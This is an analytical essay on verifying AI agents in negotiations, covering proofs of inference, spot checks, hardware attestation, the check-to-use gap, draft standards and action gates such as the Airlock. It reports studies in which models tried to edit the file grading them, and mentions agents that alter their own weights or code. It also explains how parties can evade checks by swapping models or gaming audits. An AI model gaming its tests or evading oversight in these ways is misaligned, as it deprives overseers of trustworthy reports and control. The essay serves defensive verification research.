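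Grigor and colleagues prove that the combination is sound as long as the adversary can't forge the proof for any component. The combination is therefore only as strong as its weakest verification method. Their framework accepts several methods, including zero-knowledge proofs and reports signed by special hardware.

The version they built uses notarised web transcripts, because they judged that zero-knowledge proofs needed too much computation for large models. An independent notary helps set up the encrypted connection between the agent and the company that serves the model, then signs a record of the exchange without being able to read it. B learns that the company's server really gave this reply to this request, but has to trust the company about which weights produced it. This may be good enough if A rents its model from a company with no stake in the deal, but it gives B little assurance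 if A is itself the company that runs the server.

The researchers tried the method on a trading agent that fetched prices and market sentiment and used Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to decide what to trade. A decision with notarised model calls took 5.8 seconds on average. Across five models, notarisation added roughly 15 to 80 per cent to the time for the first message. The 32nd message took two to eight times as long as it would have without notarisation, because the notary had to process an ever longer transcript.

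Grigor and colleagues acknowledge that the operator can still delay outputs, choose which to reveal, or replay old ones, since the proofs don't show when a step took place. They also acknowledge that their framework assumes one core that works step by step, whereas many newer agents run several models in parallel.

### What A chose to commit to

Proofs of inference show that A's replies came from W, but A chose W. The models that Luck and colleagues trained to pass an audit and then fail on fresh cases could pass every check in step 3. The insurer would attach a valid proof to each wrongful denial. Luck and colleagues stress that the earlier certification schemes are not technically broken. Those schemes guarantee a score on one fixed set of cases, but buyers are likely to assume the guarantee covers more.

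The attack worked even when the insurer knew only a small part of the audit data, and standard statistical tests didn't detect the tampering with the training data. Most of the experiments used decision trees, and the results for neural networks are preliminary, so the exact numbers can't be assumed to hold for an agent built on a language model.

Luck and colleagues' remedy is to draw the test cases after the commitment. They calculate that with n fresh cases and a margin of δ, the chance of a wrong verdict is at most 2e^(−2nδ²). For 10,000 cases and a margin of 2 percentage points, that is below 1 in 1,000. Barring a wrong verdict, a model that passes with a target error rate of 1 per cent has a true rate of at most 5 per cent, the target plus twice the margin.

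A 5 per cent failure rate is high for a negotiator. If a deal calls for 20 decisions and each carries an independent 5 per cent risk of a breach, the chance of at least one breach is 64 per cent. B can do better by allowing no failures in the test. A model that fails in 0.5 per cent of cases has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through 1,400 fresh cases without a mistake. Over 20 decisions, a 0.5 per cent failure rate means a 10 per cent risk of at least one breach.

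These figures hold only if the deal produces inputs like the test cases. An insurer's customers submit their claims without caring which ones its model gets wrong. In a negotiation, A writes part of the input and may know exactly which inputs W fails on. So proving every message makes the quality of the certificate matter more, because a party that can't replace W has a strong incentive to look for inputs that make it fail.

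Gong and colleagues found that a valid proof of inference doesn't establish that the provider did as much computing as the declared architecture implies. A provider can commit to weights that make a large architecture behave exactly like a much smaller model, then run only the small one. In their tests, proving took about as long as for a genuine model of the declared size, but answering took only as much computing as the small model needed. The genuine larger model took 2.4 times as long as the small one to read the prompt and 3.1 times as long to generate text.

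Extra proofs that the weights aren't trivial would be slow and might miss other versions of the trick. The conference reviewers who accepted the paper doubted that providers have much reason to try it, since users mostly judge a model by its answers. The finding is a limited problem for B, because W is still the model behind c even if it is hollow, and it either satisfies P or doesn't. B would be misled only if it took the declared size as evidence of competence, which it can avoid by testing competence directly.

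### Cost and spot checks

Proving a reply takes far longer than generating it. Sanjaya and colleagues tested GPT-2, a 2019 language model that is tiny by current standards, with 124 million weights. On a machine with 192 processor cores, generating a response for 64 tokens took 94.55 milliseconds, and proving it with the existing system zkGPT took 147.7 seconds, over 1,500 times as long. Their own method, which splits the proof into parts and works on them in parallel, cut this to 30.6 seconds. B could verify either proof in about 0.3 seconds. Proving is much faster on graphics processors. *Sable* (2026) cites a zero-knowledge system, FlashProve, that needs 0.56 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per token for each weight the model uses. At that rate, 1,000 tokens from a model that uses 30 billion weights would take about 17 seconds to prove. The proof must also cover the tokens the model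 reads, so a transcript of 100,000 tokens would take at least 28 minutes, unless the system could reuse work from earlier turns.

A party could do this for a few important messages, but hardly for rapid haggling. The obvious way to reduce the work is to prove only some messages. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that fully proves a random sample of requests and links the rest in a chain of hashes, so that the provider can't rewrite them later. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) instead makes each check faster. The provider commits to the whole calculation, which takes 5.8 milliseconds for a model with 7 billion weights, and then reveals only selected paths through the network. An older system needed 388 seconds for a full proof of the same model. However, the faster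 check sacrifices some secrecy, because the revealed paths include the weights along them.

Random checks are good at catching a party that keeps substituting another model. If B checks 1 per cent of messages and A sends 300 from a cheaper model, B has about a 95 per cent chance of catching A. If A substitutes the model for only one message, B will miss it 99 times out of 100, and in a negotiation one message can be enough to commit the entire breach.

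In the earlier example, A's gain from a breach could be anything up to 40, and B should sign only if substitution costs A at least 16. If A loses 40 when B catches a substitution and nothing otherwise, B has to check at least 40 per cent of messages. To check only 1 per cent, B would need a penalty of 1,600.

Instead of choosing messages at random, B can wait to see which ones matter and demand proofs for those, or ask someone both sides trust to recompute them. This is possible because, as Gong and colleagues note, a provider can produce a proof after it has sent the reply, as long as it can repeat the calculation exactly. Checking this way avoids nearly all the work of proving every message, but by the time A fails to produce a proof, B may already have shipped the goods. Late proofs restrain A only if it has left a deposit or expects to do more business. When B must be right about a message,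 such as the signature on the deal, it should wait for the proof before it acts.

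## The case for attesting the machine that runs the agent

Proofs of inference are slow because they have to convince B without any trusted help from the computer that did the work. If B trusts one component of that computer, it can get an answer much faster. Many recent processors support remote attestation, which means they can send a distant verifier a signed report about the software they have loaded. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) attached such a report to each of an agent's replies, and each report took about a tenth of a second to produce. An attestation report is also about a particular machine at a particular time, whereas a proof about c and P is not.

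### From the chip to the signed report

B starts by trusting a component in the chip and the manufacturer's key, which together form the hardware root of trust. The chip holds a secret signing key that ordinary software cannot read. The manufacturer certifies this key, and B checks the certificate against the manufacturer's published public key. The chip also provides a trusted execution environment, a protected area where the machine's operator cannot read or alter a running program's memory.

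Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, built a system called Omega on hardware of this kind, with a main processor from AMD and a graphics processor from NVIDIA. It starts up in stages:

1. The AMD hardware hashes a small program called the trusted monitor before running it. A hash taken for this purpose is called a measurement.
2. The monitor loads the firmware, and the firmware loads the main platform software. The system hashes each of these as it loads and stops if the hash differs from a reference value stored in the monitor.
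3. The platform software checks a signed report from the graphics processor, which gives its identity, firmware version and security features, and opens an encrypted channel to it.
4. When a user first calls an agent, the platform fetches the agent's code, model weights, adapters and rules. It hashes each one and keeps the results in protected memory.

The order matters because the system hashes each component before that component can interfere. A tampered platform could report false hashes for everything it loaded later, but the system would already have recorded the platform's own hash. These systems usually link the measurements in a chain of hashes, like the one that protects the record of a conversation, so the final value matches only one sequence of components. The chip signs the measurements, and B compares them with the ones it expects.

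B needs to see the program to know what to expect. If the program is public, B can build it and compute the hash itself. If A keeps it secret, B can learn from the hash only that A loaded some program, which might include an instruction to switch models later. The best arrangement for a bargain is therefore a public program that loads secret weights. The program can read W and the randomness ρ, recompute the commitment, and put the result in the report. If the result is c, B knows that the program loaded the weights covered by A's proof. The program can do the same for a secret prompt.

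The machine can also replace the zero-knowledge proof about P by running a public program in its protected area that tests W on the auditor's cases and reports the score. Jin and colleagues cite earlier systems that do this and describe them as an efficient alternative to zero-knowledge proofs, which they say require a prohibitive amount of computation.

### A fresh number and a key

A signed report is a file, so A could save one and resend it after changing the agent. To prevent this, B sends a fresh random number, called a nonce, which the chip includes in what it signs. The chip couldn't have signed that number before B chose it, so B knows that the report is newer than its request. But Tsyrulnikov (2026), in *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)*, a draft standard for signed records of model replies, points out that an auditor who sees the nonce later can't tell whether it was fresh.

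The nonce also doesn't show which program B is talking to. A could keep one honest machine running, forward B's nonce to it, pass the report back, and negotiate using a different agent on another machine. Omega prevents this by including a hash of a public key in the report. When the nonce arrives, the protected program generates a secret key and a matching public key. It then requests a report that contains the nonce, the hash of the public key, and a hash of the graphics processor's own report.

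The keys are for a Diffie–Hellman exchange, which lets two parties agree on a secret number over a line that anyone can read. Suppose the public starting numbers are 5 and 23. The program picks 3 as its secret and publishes the remainder when 5^3 is divided by 23, which is 10. B checks that the hash of 10 is the one in the report, picks 9 as its secret, and sends 11, the remainder for 5^9. The program then computes 11^3, B computes 10^9, and both get a remainder of 20 when they divide by 23. When the numbers are hundreds of digits long, an eavesdropper who sees the two published values can't feasibly work out the shared one.

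B and the program use the shared number to encrypt the rest of the conversation. A's other agent doesn't know the program's secret, so it can't read B's messages or write replies that B will accept. If it offers B its own public key, that key won't match the report. The measured program could still give the secret away, but B can rule this out by reading the program's code.

### Attested at noon, changed at 12:01

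Suppose B sends a nonce at noon and gets back a report that A's machine has loaded W with the agreed prompt. At 12:01 A's engineers load the fine-tuned weights W′. At 12:05 the agent decides to send B's goods late. The noon report is still authentic and correct, because the machine did have W loaded at noon. The interval between when B checks the machine and when B relies on it is the check-to-use gap.

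De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon (2020), in *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation*, study this gap in small devices such as sensors (TOCTOU stands for "time of check, time of use"). They explain that ordinary attestation provides no information about a device before the measurement or between two measurements. In their example, sensors across a city record electricity use and attest once per billing cycle. An attacker can install software that misreports the readings, then restore the original just before the next check. The attacker may not need to know the schedule, because the request arrives over a network and the malicious software can detect the request and erase itself.

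If B attests the machine again at 12:10, A could briefly delay the request, put W back, and then answer it. Unannounced checks at random times don't help much. If A needs the substitute for only ten seconds to write one message, and B's check captures the machine's state at one random moment each hour, the chance of catching A is 1 in 360.

To be sure of catching every change, B would have to measure so often that no change could be made and reversed between measurements. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon calculate how much processor time this would take. They assume that the fastest malicious program needs a million processor cycles to arrive, act and erase itself, so the device can do at most a million cycles of useful work between measurements. Measuring just 4 kilobytes of memory takes 3.6 million cycles, which leaves the device less than 22 per cent of its time for its job. The weights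 of a large language model take up millions of times as much memory.

### A protected record of the last change

The two researchers and their colleagues therefore designed a method called RATA, in which the hardware records when the memory last changed. When a small circuit detects any write to the device's program memory, it copies the current time into a reserved slot. Software cannot write to this slot, and any attempt resets the device. The signed report also covers the slot, so nobody can alter the recorded time without invalidating the report.

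With such a circuit in A's machine, the report at 12:10 would show W in memory and a last change at 12:09. B knows nobody was supposed to change anything after noon, so it rejects the report. A can't hide the change by undoing it, because undoing it is another write. Restarting the device also updates the slot.

Many cheap devices have no reliable clock, so a second version of RATA stores B's challenges instead of times. When the device receives an authenticated challenge, the circuit copies it into the slot only if the memory has changed since the previous check. For example, suppose the slot holds the noon challenge. When B checks again at 12:10, the slot will hold the 12:10 challenge if the memory has changed since noon, and the noon challenge if it hasn't.

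The researchers define security for such schemes as a game. The verifier picks a starting time, and the attacker wins if it gets an acceptable report even though the memory differed from the expected contents at some point since then. The researchers prove that an attacker with realistic computing power has only a negligible chance of winning against either version, provided the underlying attestation is sound and nobody tampers with the hardware.

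B would still learn about the change only after the decision at 12:05. The researchers stress that attestation detects changes but doesn't prevent them. Detection may be enough if B hasn't paid yet, but it helps little if the agent has already passed on B's secrets.

RATA would also be hard to apply to an AI agent. It was built for microcontrollers with about 64 kilobytes of addressable memory, and it covers only their program memory, because nothing stored as data can run on these devices. An agent's weights and prompt are data, yet they largely determine what it does. A version for agents would have to monitor the memory of a graphics processor, where the weights are usually stored while the model runs. It also couldn't flag every change as suspicious, because the conversation record grows with each message.

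### A signing key that only the measured program can use

B can prevent the harm by accepting only messages signed with a key that only the measured program can use. The program can generate the key inside the protected area and put the public half in the attestation report, as Tsyrulnikov's draft describes for hardware from Amazon and Intel. Alternatively, a key service that B trusts can hold the key and release it only to a machine whose report shows the approved measurements. A released key can survive a restart, but a key that exists only in the program's memory is lost, so B has to attest the machine again.

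In the noon example, A has to stop the program at 12:01 to load one that uses W′, which erases the key in the protected memory. The new program has a different measurement, so the key service refuses its request for a key. At 12:05 the new agent can write any message it likes, but B ignores it because it has no valid signature. This has much the same effect as demanding a proof of inference with every message, and takes a small fraction of the computation.

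Attestation works only if the program can't change while it holds the key. If the measured program has a command for loading new weights, A can use it after start-up, and the program will keep the key and the same start-up measurements. B therefore has to read the public program and confirm that it loads the weights once, never writes to them again, and gives A no way to log in or install updates. Tsyrulnikov's draft also tells verifiers to reject a machine running in debug mode when they need a secure machine for production. Without debug mode, A has no maintenance access to the protected memory.

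Omega addresses part of this with hardware privilege levels. The agents run at the lowest level, and a separate service holds the weights in memory that the agents can't reach. These agents could not edit W the way Fan and colleagues' model edited its own weights file. But Bodea and colleagues assume that a component keeps behaving as measured after the system validates it, and they don't try to defend against it being compromised later. An agent that patches its own code in memory, as Gödel Agent does, would violate that assumption without changing any measurement taken when it loaded.

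Signing inside the protected area also makes it harder for A to redraw replies until one suits it, because the measured program can draw the random numbers itself and sign only the first reply. A might still restore an old copy of the agent's memory and ask again. Omega stores each entry in an agent's long-term memory with a number from a trusted counter that only goes up, so the platform can recognise an old copy. A can still cut the power or the network connection, and do things that need no signature.

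### What has to be measured

A conventional program's code largely determines its behaviour, so B can learn much about that behaviour from a measurement of the code. For an agent, B also needs measurements of the weights, adapters, prompt and tools, and of any other agents that contribute to a decision. Omega comes closest to covering them all. After each task, it produces a report that covers the user's input and policy, the result, and stored measurements of the agent's code, model, adapters and rules. Because these measurements are stored, the system doesn't have to hash the whole model again for every request.

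Omega treats outside tools and agents as untrusted until the system has measured and authenticated them. But a tool on another company's server may not offer a measurement. B can then use authentication to learn who runs the tool, but not what it does. Omega limits the damage by checking every tool call and every message to another agent against a written policy.

Jin and colleagues made nearly the opposite choice. They measure a public wrapper program that contains a guardrail, a filter that checks an agent's replies for unsafe or false content. Only after the measurement does the wrapper load the developer's agent, which stays secret. Each reply comes with a report that includes a hash of the user's message and the reply. They tested this on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, which called OpenAI's GPT-5.1 over the internet. When they altered a line of the guardrail, a byte of the report, and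 the reply shown to the user, verification caught all three changes. Replies took 34 per cent longer on average than on an ordinary machine. The machine cost 18.5 times as much per hour as a small ordinary one that could have run the agent.

With this design, A could change its agent's prompt, tools and even its model between two messages, and the measurement would stay the same. The report establishes only that the reply passed through the guardrail. Jin and colleagues warn against reading more into it:

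- The guardrail makes mistakes, so a reply that passes it may still be unsafe or false.
- The developer can read the guardrail's code and look for ways to fool it. A financial news agent, for example, could give false advice and present a valid proof with it.
- The unmeasured agent might exploit a flaw in the wrapper to avoid the guardrail altogether, for instance by running commands inside the protected area. As a precaution, they suggest that the wrapper accept only prompt text from the developer, and no code.

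They conclude that nobody should advertise such a proof as a proof of safety. The second warning is especially serious in a negotiation, because A can read the guardrail's code when it chooses its agent.

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, by Nguyen and Husain (2026), covers checks between organisations. In the software they released, an organisation can issue its agent a certificate that lists the approved model and tools and a hash of the approved system prompt. With every request, the agent then has to send a signed report of what it is running, and the receiving organisation compares the report with the certificate.

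The experiments used a simulation in which the check was a direct comparison, without signed reports. When an agent's model was secretly replaced, the attack was stopped in every trial with the check and in none without it. The replacement model did its job competently, so its replies gave no sign of the switch. For attacks that altered the system prompt, the check raised the share stopped from 27 to 100 per cent.

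In the simulation, though, the check happened only once, when a request first entered the group of organisations. If the first agent passed the task to another office or organisation, nobody checked the model, tools or prompt of the agent that received it. A could therefore have an approved agent receive the request and an unapproved one make the decision. Nguyen and Husain say that a real deployment would check the receiving agent each time a task is passed on.

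ATI's released software also relies on reports from the agent's own host, without a hardware root of trust. These reports can reveal an unauthorised change on an honest host, but a dishonest host can falsify them. In a negotiation, A controls the host and also issues the certificate with the approved list. ATI could therefore help B detect an intruder who had tampered with A's agent, but not cheating by A.

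| Part of the agent | Bodea and colleagues | Jin and colleagues | Nguyen and Husain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hashed when the platform loads them | Not measured | Running model compared with the approved one |
| Adapters | Hashed | Not measured | No separate check |
| Prompt | Measured before it can influence the agent | Not measured | Hash compared with the approved one |
| Tools | Measured and authenticated, with each call checked against a policy | Not measured, though the wrapper can filter calls | Selected tools compared with the approved ones |
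| Other agents | Measured and authenticated, with messages checked against a policy | Not measured | Not checked after the first agent |
| Basis for trusting the report | AMD and NVIDIA hardware | Amazon's cloud platform | The agent's own host |

### Draft standards

If every vendor used its own format, B would need different software for each partner. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, already has a general format for signed claims about a device. *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*, by Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, defines this format, and the IETF lists the document as a Proposed Standard. The format has no fields specific to AI models, but several people have proposed additions in Internet-Drafts, which are working documents that lapse after six months unless someone renews them.

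*Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, Morand and Liu, 2026) proposes fields for a hash of the model's weights and architecture, the training data, and the services an agent may call. Reports can be nested, so a platform can list each of its agents and each agent can list each of its models, such as two models it routes requests between. When a model is available only through another company's service, the agent gives the model's identifier, and the verifier relies on that company to vouch for it. The draft leaves prompts and tools to future work, so it has no field that would reveal a new prompt. It is an individual submission that the IETF has not endorsed, and the version of 23 February 2026 was set to expire on 27 August.

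Tsyrulnikov's draft, dated 5 July 2026, is also a work in progress and expires on 6 January 2027 unless renewed. It defines a receipt for a single reply. The receipt contains hashes of the model, the request, the reply and the machine's attestation report, all signed with the protected key. Tsyrulnikov acknowledges that some of these items prove little. For example, the model hash identifies a set of files but doesn't by itself show that the program loaded them, or that it ran them without rounding the weights first.

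The attestation report behind a receipt typically dates from when the machine started. A valid receipt can therefore show that a reply came from the attested program, but it doesn't include a new measurement of the machine for that reply. The check-to-use gap remains unless the program can't change after it starts. Receipts also carry sequence numbers, which let B notice a receipt missing from the middle of a series, but not a final receipt that A never sent.

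The draft excludes graphics processors and chains of several agents. Leaving out graphics processors is a major omission, since they usually do most of the arithmetic in a large language model. An earlier proposal for attesting what an agent can do, the IETF's *Capability Attestation Extensions for the Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*, has expired.

### Trusting the manufacturer and the owner

All these reports depend on the root of trust. A manufacturer that wanted to deceive B could certify a key for a chip that signs whatever A tells it to sign. Bodea and colleagues assume that the hardware works correctly. Jin and colleagues trust Amazon to measure the code properly and protect the signing keys, which is reasonable unless Amazon is one of the negotiators. Tsyrulnikov's draft states that a flaw in the hardware, the firmware or the supply chain would void every guarantee that depends on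 the protected area. Two governments, or companies from rival countries, might not find a manufacturer that both trust.

The owner of the machine is a bigger worry in most negotiations. Cloud companies sell protected computing largely to customers who don't want to trust the cloud operator with their data. The customer checks the report, and the operator usually has little to gain from attacking that customer. But when A runs its agent on its own machine, A has physical control and would also profit from a false report.

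People with physical access to a machine have defeated protection of this kind. Bodea and colleagues exclude physical attacks from Omega's threat model, and De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon exclude tampering with the hardware. Their guarantees therefore don't apply if A physically attacks its own machine.

How much this matters depends on what an attack costs and what A could gain from it. In the earlier example, B should sign only if substituting the agent costs A at least 16. If defeating the hardware costs A more than that for each deal, attestation is good enough even though it can be broken. But A might reuse a successful attack. If it works for 20 similar deals before anyone notices, it has to cost at least 320 for attestation to protect each of them, or 3,200 if the possible gain from each breach is ten times as large. Attestation on A's own machine is therefore more convincing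 for a routine purchase than for a treaty.

One reply is that A and B could put the machine in a data centre whose operator has no stake in the deal, and A would run its agent there without touching the hardware. Cloud providers already do something close to this for many agents. A and B could also seal the machine and let both sides send inspectors.

Attestation and the trusted execution environment reduce how much A and B each have to trust the custodian. The custodian could tell B which program is running, but with attestation, a custodian that wanted to help A cheat would have to attack the hardware as well as lie. The trusted execution environment also keeps W secret from the custodian unless the custodian attacks it. A's main loss is control, because it can no longer move or repair the machine alone and depends on the custodian to keep the machine running for the length of the deal.

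Another reply is to use chips from independent manufacturers. Two protected machines, each with a different maker's chip, would run W on the same input, and B would accept only an output that both had signed. If each chip has a 5 per cent chance of being compromised and the two risks are independent, the chance that both are compromised is 0.25 per cent, so B gets a much more reliable signature. But W is now in two places, and an attacker who breaks either chip might be able to read it. The chance that at least one chip is compromised is 9.75 per cent, which nearly doubles the risk to A's secrets.

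The two machines would also have to produce exactly the same reply. Tsyrulnikov notes that models running on graphics hardware generally don't reproduce their results bit for bit, even from one run to the next. A shared seed and the whole-number arithmetic that proofs of inference already use would solve this. Making the machines independent is harder. If A owns both, it has physical access to both, and the skill and equipment it used to compromise the first may help with the second. A second manufacturer protects B mainly against a dishonest or careless chip maker, so B would still want someone other than A to look after the machines. Rivals that can't agree on chips or a custodian would need a way to verify each other's computing without hardware they both trust.

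## The case for restricting what any agent can do

Proofs of inference and attestation are both meant to ensure that W determines A's acts. B may not need that assurance if something outside A's control stops every act that would break the deal. B can then sign without knowing whether W, a retrained model or one of A's employees makes the decisions.

In the formula p = qh + (1 − q)s, a proof about W raises only h, the chance that W would honour the deal. A barrier that works against every agent also raises s, the chance that a substitute would honour it. If h and s both reach 1, p is 1 whatever the value of q.

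### Commitment devices

Chan and colleagues use the term "commitment device" for any mechanism that can enforce a commitment. One of their examples is escrow, in which a third party holds money until the terms of the deal determine who gets it. Suppose A leaves a deposit of 30, which goes to B if A's side breaks the deal. In the earlier example, B got 50 from a deal that A honoured, nothing from a broken one and 30 from walking away. With the deposit, B gets at least 30 in every case, so B can sign without knowing anything about A's agent. This works only if the escrow holder can recognise a breach, A can afford to tie up the money, and money can compensate B for what it loses.

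Under a legal contract, A faces a similar loss but doesn't have to put up the money in advance. As Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) note in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, the law doesn't generally treat an AI agent as a person who can be liable for a breach, though the people or companies behind it may be. This helps B, because a liable party usually stays liable when it changes its agent. But B has to prove the breach and win in a court whose orders A obeys, and compensation can't undo every harm. Chan and colleagues add that it is unclear how reliably language-model agents will respond to legal threats, which matters if nobody at A is supervising the agent.

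They expect more in the short term from smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. Party A can publish a program that pays party B under certain conditions, and B can read it before agreeing. The blockchain serves as the shared computer that Tennenholtz assumed, because it runs the same program that B read and carries out the payment. But the program can act only on data it receives, so an agreement about the condition of a building requires a reliable digital source of information about the building.

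All these devices are outside the agent. Chan and colleagues point out the weakness of building one into the agent's weights. A party that modifies the weights so that the agent will take some promised action can still shut the agent down.

### A proof with every act

Ciliberto and his co-authors want to enforce agreements about bookings and documents as well as payments. They borrow an idea from proof-carrying code, a technique from the 1990s in which a program arrives with a proof of its own safety and the recipient checks the proof before running the program. In their system, each of the agent's acts arrives with a proof that it respects the contract:

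1. The parties write the contract in a formal language. It contains clauses that must hold at every moment, a goal, and usually a deadline.
2. Both parties use remote attestation to check the Airlock, a sandbox that runs public software. They put into its custody whatever the contract protects, such as money or documents.
3. The agent runs inside the Airlock. To book, pay or send anything, it submits a call to one of the contract's tools, together with a proof that the call keeps the clauses true.
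4. A small program checks the proof. If the proof is correct, the Airlock carries out the call and returns the result. Otherwise nothing happens, and the agent gets an error message.
5. When the agent proves that it has reached the goal, the Airlock pays out the escrow without asking anyone for approval. If the deadline approaches first, the Airlock ends the contract and refunds the money.

In their main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The agency's agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, including fees, send the passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. No formula can determine whether a hotel is good, so the parties fix a language model and a prompt in advance and accept its ratings. The Airlock holds the passport and the agency's 300-euro fee.

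The agency's agent first tries to book the Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no recorded rating, so the agent can't prove that the booking complies with the contract, and the Airlock blocks it. The agent requests a rating and gets a 5. It tries again and gets the same answer, because the Airlock has recorded it. It then gets an 8 for the Hotel Aurora and books a room there for 900 euros.

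Later, a scammer emails to ask that the passport be sent to an unfamiliar address. The agent tries to comply, but the Airlock blocks it again, without having to detect the fraud. The agent's attempt to claim its fee before the consulate has granted the visa also fails. Once the visa is granted and the bookings are complete, the same claim succeeds, and the family can't withhold the 300 euros.

The Airlock works out for itself what the agent has to prove:

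> For every state s that fits what the agent can see and satisfies the clauses, and every state s′ that the call could lead to from s, the clauses hold in s′.

After the Aurora booking, 1,100 euros remain. The agent can prove that a booking capped at 1,100 is safe, but no valid proof exists for one capped at 1,101. The states s′ include those in the middle of a call, so the agent can't briefly overspend and then cancel. The proof must also show that the tool's description covers the call. Otherwise there would be no states s′ to check, and the statement would be vacuously true.

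The agent has to find such a proof, which can be hard, but checking it is easy. The parties can therefore state what must stay true and let the agent do anything it can prove compatible with that. They don't need to list permitted actions and work out in advance that every combination is safe. A price or a booking may change while the agent prepares a proof, so the proof also has to allow for a stated number of steps that the Airlock takes on its own in the meantime.

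### The theorem and its assumptions

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that, under seven assumptions, four things hold for every agent, however hostile, and for every series of calls and proofs. The protection the parties formally specified holds in the world from the start of the contract until it closes. The Airlock pays out the escrow only if the goal has been reached. It ends the contract early only if it has found that one of the agreed conditions for doing so is met. If there is a deadline, settlement or termination begins by then.

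| Assumption | What it requires | How it could fail in the travel contract |
|---|---|---|
| Sound checking | The checker accepts only correct proofs | A bug lets through a booking for 1,200 euros |
| Coverage | The tools' descriptions include every change a call can cause in the records | The booking tool sometimes books two rooms |
| Control | The Airlock starts the contract in a state that satisfies the clauses, and its own steps keep them true | It waits one step too long and passes the deadline |
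| Execution integrity | The Airlock runs exactly the call whose proof it checked | Someone changes the amount after the check |
| Fidelity | The records stay true of the world | A hotel charges more than the agreed maximum |
| Adequacy | If the records satisfy the clauses, the specified protection holds | The clauses cap each booking, but the family wanted to cap the total |
| Isolation | The agent can act only through its calls | The agent reaches the internet and emails a hotel directly |

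The proof is by induction. The contract starts in a state that satisfies the clauses. Its state can change only during a call with a checked proof or during one of the Airlock's own steps, and both keep the clauses true. Given fidelity and adequacy, the result holds for the world as well as the records, and given isolation, it holds for every agent.

Several of the assumptions concern the hardware, but none concerns what the agent wants or how it reasons. Ciliberto and colleagues write that anyone may host an Airlock, because the parties check what runs, not who runs it. Since they check by remote attestation, a neutral host is still safer than an Airlock in A's own building. Attesting the Airlock instead of the agent spares B from keeping up with changes in A's model, because the Airlock can stay the same from deal to deal.

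The published work includes code and computer-checked proofs, but no measurements of how often agents can find the proofs they need in time, or what resources the search takes. An agent that can't find a proof can't act, even when the action would be harmless.

### Learning without gaining authority

A travel contract lasts a month and covers one job, but *Governed Individuation* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) deals with agents that keep learning for as long as they run. Qin and colleagues observe that an identity based on a hash of an agent's weights becomes invalid at the first update. They instead hash the agent's mandate, its prohibitions and the upper limit of its authority, which should all stay fixed. The system recomputes this hash every time the agent starts. The agent's weights, memory and skills are not hashed and can change freely.

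A gate then checks each action's effects, which one can picture as a row of yes-or-no entries such as "changes source code", "changes a test" or "reads a secret". The gate allows an action only if the operator has permitted all its effects. Relabelling a forbidden action doesn't get it past the gate, because the gate checks which file the action touches. Combinations of actions need their own entries. An agent may have permission to read a secret and to send data over the network, but doing one after the other could leak the secret. The row therefore includes an entry for secret data flowing to the network, which only the combination triggers.

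Qin and colleagues prove that over n checks the chance of any unauthorised effect is at most

δ_A(n) + δ_impl + δ_hash,

where δ_A(n) is the chance that the gate misjudges an action's effects at least once, δ_impl the chance that something bypasses the gate, and δ_hash the chance that someone passes off different rules under the same hash. Nothing the agent learns appears in this sum, provided the agent can't write to the gate, the rules or the operator's signing keys. An agent that rewrote its own weights every night would have the same bound as one that never changed.

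Qin and colleagues tested the gate on two small open models, which had to repair faulty code while repeated messages told them that they were still failing. Without the gate, the models tried to edit the file that graded them in 27 and 31 per cent of runs, and in all 12 runs of each model's worst task. With the gate, no such edit went through. The researchers then attacked the gate with 32 disguised actions. A version that looked for forbidden names let 75 per cent of them through, while a version that also traced which files an action opened let none through. That is a good result, but a gate with a true failure rate of several per cent could easily produce it, and an opponent would search for actions that get through. The researchers acknowledge that no method can correctly judge the effects of every possible program.

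Under the scheme, raising the limit on the agent's authority requires the operator's signature and changes the hash, while lowering it requires no one's approval. This protects an operator from its own agent, but in a negotiation the operator is A, the party B wants to bind, and A can sign any increase it likes. B would have to insist on countersigning every increase, or stop dealing with A's agent as soon as the hash changed.

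### Private evidence and the incentive to join

The Airlock can check a budget because it keeps the records, but sometimes A won't want anyone else to see the relevant data. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes that an agent attach to each action a short cryptographic proof, zero-knowledge where needed, that the action satisfies an agreed rule. The receiving system rejects any action without a valid proof. A could then prove to a bank that its account covers a payment without revealing the balance.

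To make this possible, Gabbay translates logical rules into arithmetic in which 0 stands for true and any positive number for false. An equation becomes the square of the difference between its two sides. "And" becomes addition, because a sum of numbers that can't be negative is 0 only if all of them are. "Or" becomes multiplication, because a product is 0 if any factor is. Take the rule "the amount is 900, and the recipient is number 1 or number 2". With a for the amount and r for the recipient, it becomes

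(a − 900)² + (r − 1)²(r − 2)².

A payment of 900 to recipient 2 makes the rule's expression equal 0, so it passes. The same payment to recipient 3 makes the expression equal 4, so it fails. Cryptographic proof systems can show that such an expression equals 0 while hiding some of the numbers in it. The scheme is still a proposal, and its overhead hasn't been measured. Gabbay also stresses that a certificate can't show that anyone chose the right rule.

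A gate is also useless if the parties choose not to use it. Ondras's *Lean-Verified Handshake* studies this problem in stag hunts, games in which everyone does best if all cooperate but cooperating alone is worse than defecting, so a cautious player defects. The agents declare "cooperate" or "defect" through a wrapper that makes the declaration binding, without having to read each other's code. The paper gives a computer-checked proof that declaring "cooperate" never leaves an agent worse off than declaring "defect" and sometimes leaves it better off.

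Under one simple rule with this property, both agents cooperate if both declare "cooperate", and both defect otherwise. If joint cooperation is worth 4 to each and joint defection 3, an agent that declares "cooperate" gets 4 or 3, while one that declares "defect" always gets 3. The proof assumes that every agent goes through the wrapper and that a trusted source of information reports truthfully. Ondras only sketches how attestation might support this, so the result gives agents a reason to accept a working gate but doesn't provide the gate itself.

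### Acts outside the gate

When an act has to go through a gate, every call gets the same check, so none of the substitutions that defeated the proof about W alone matters.

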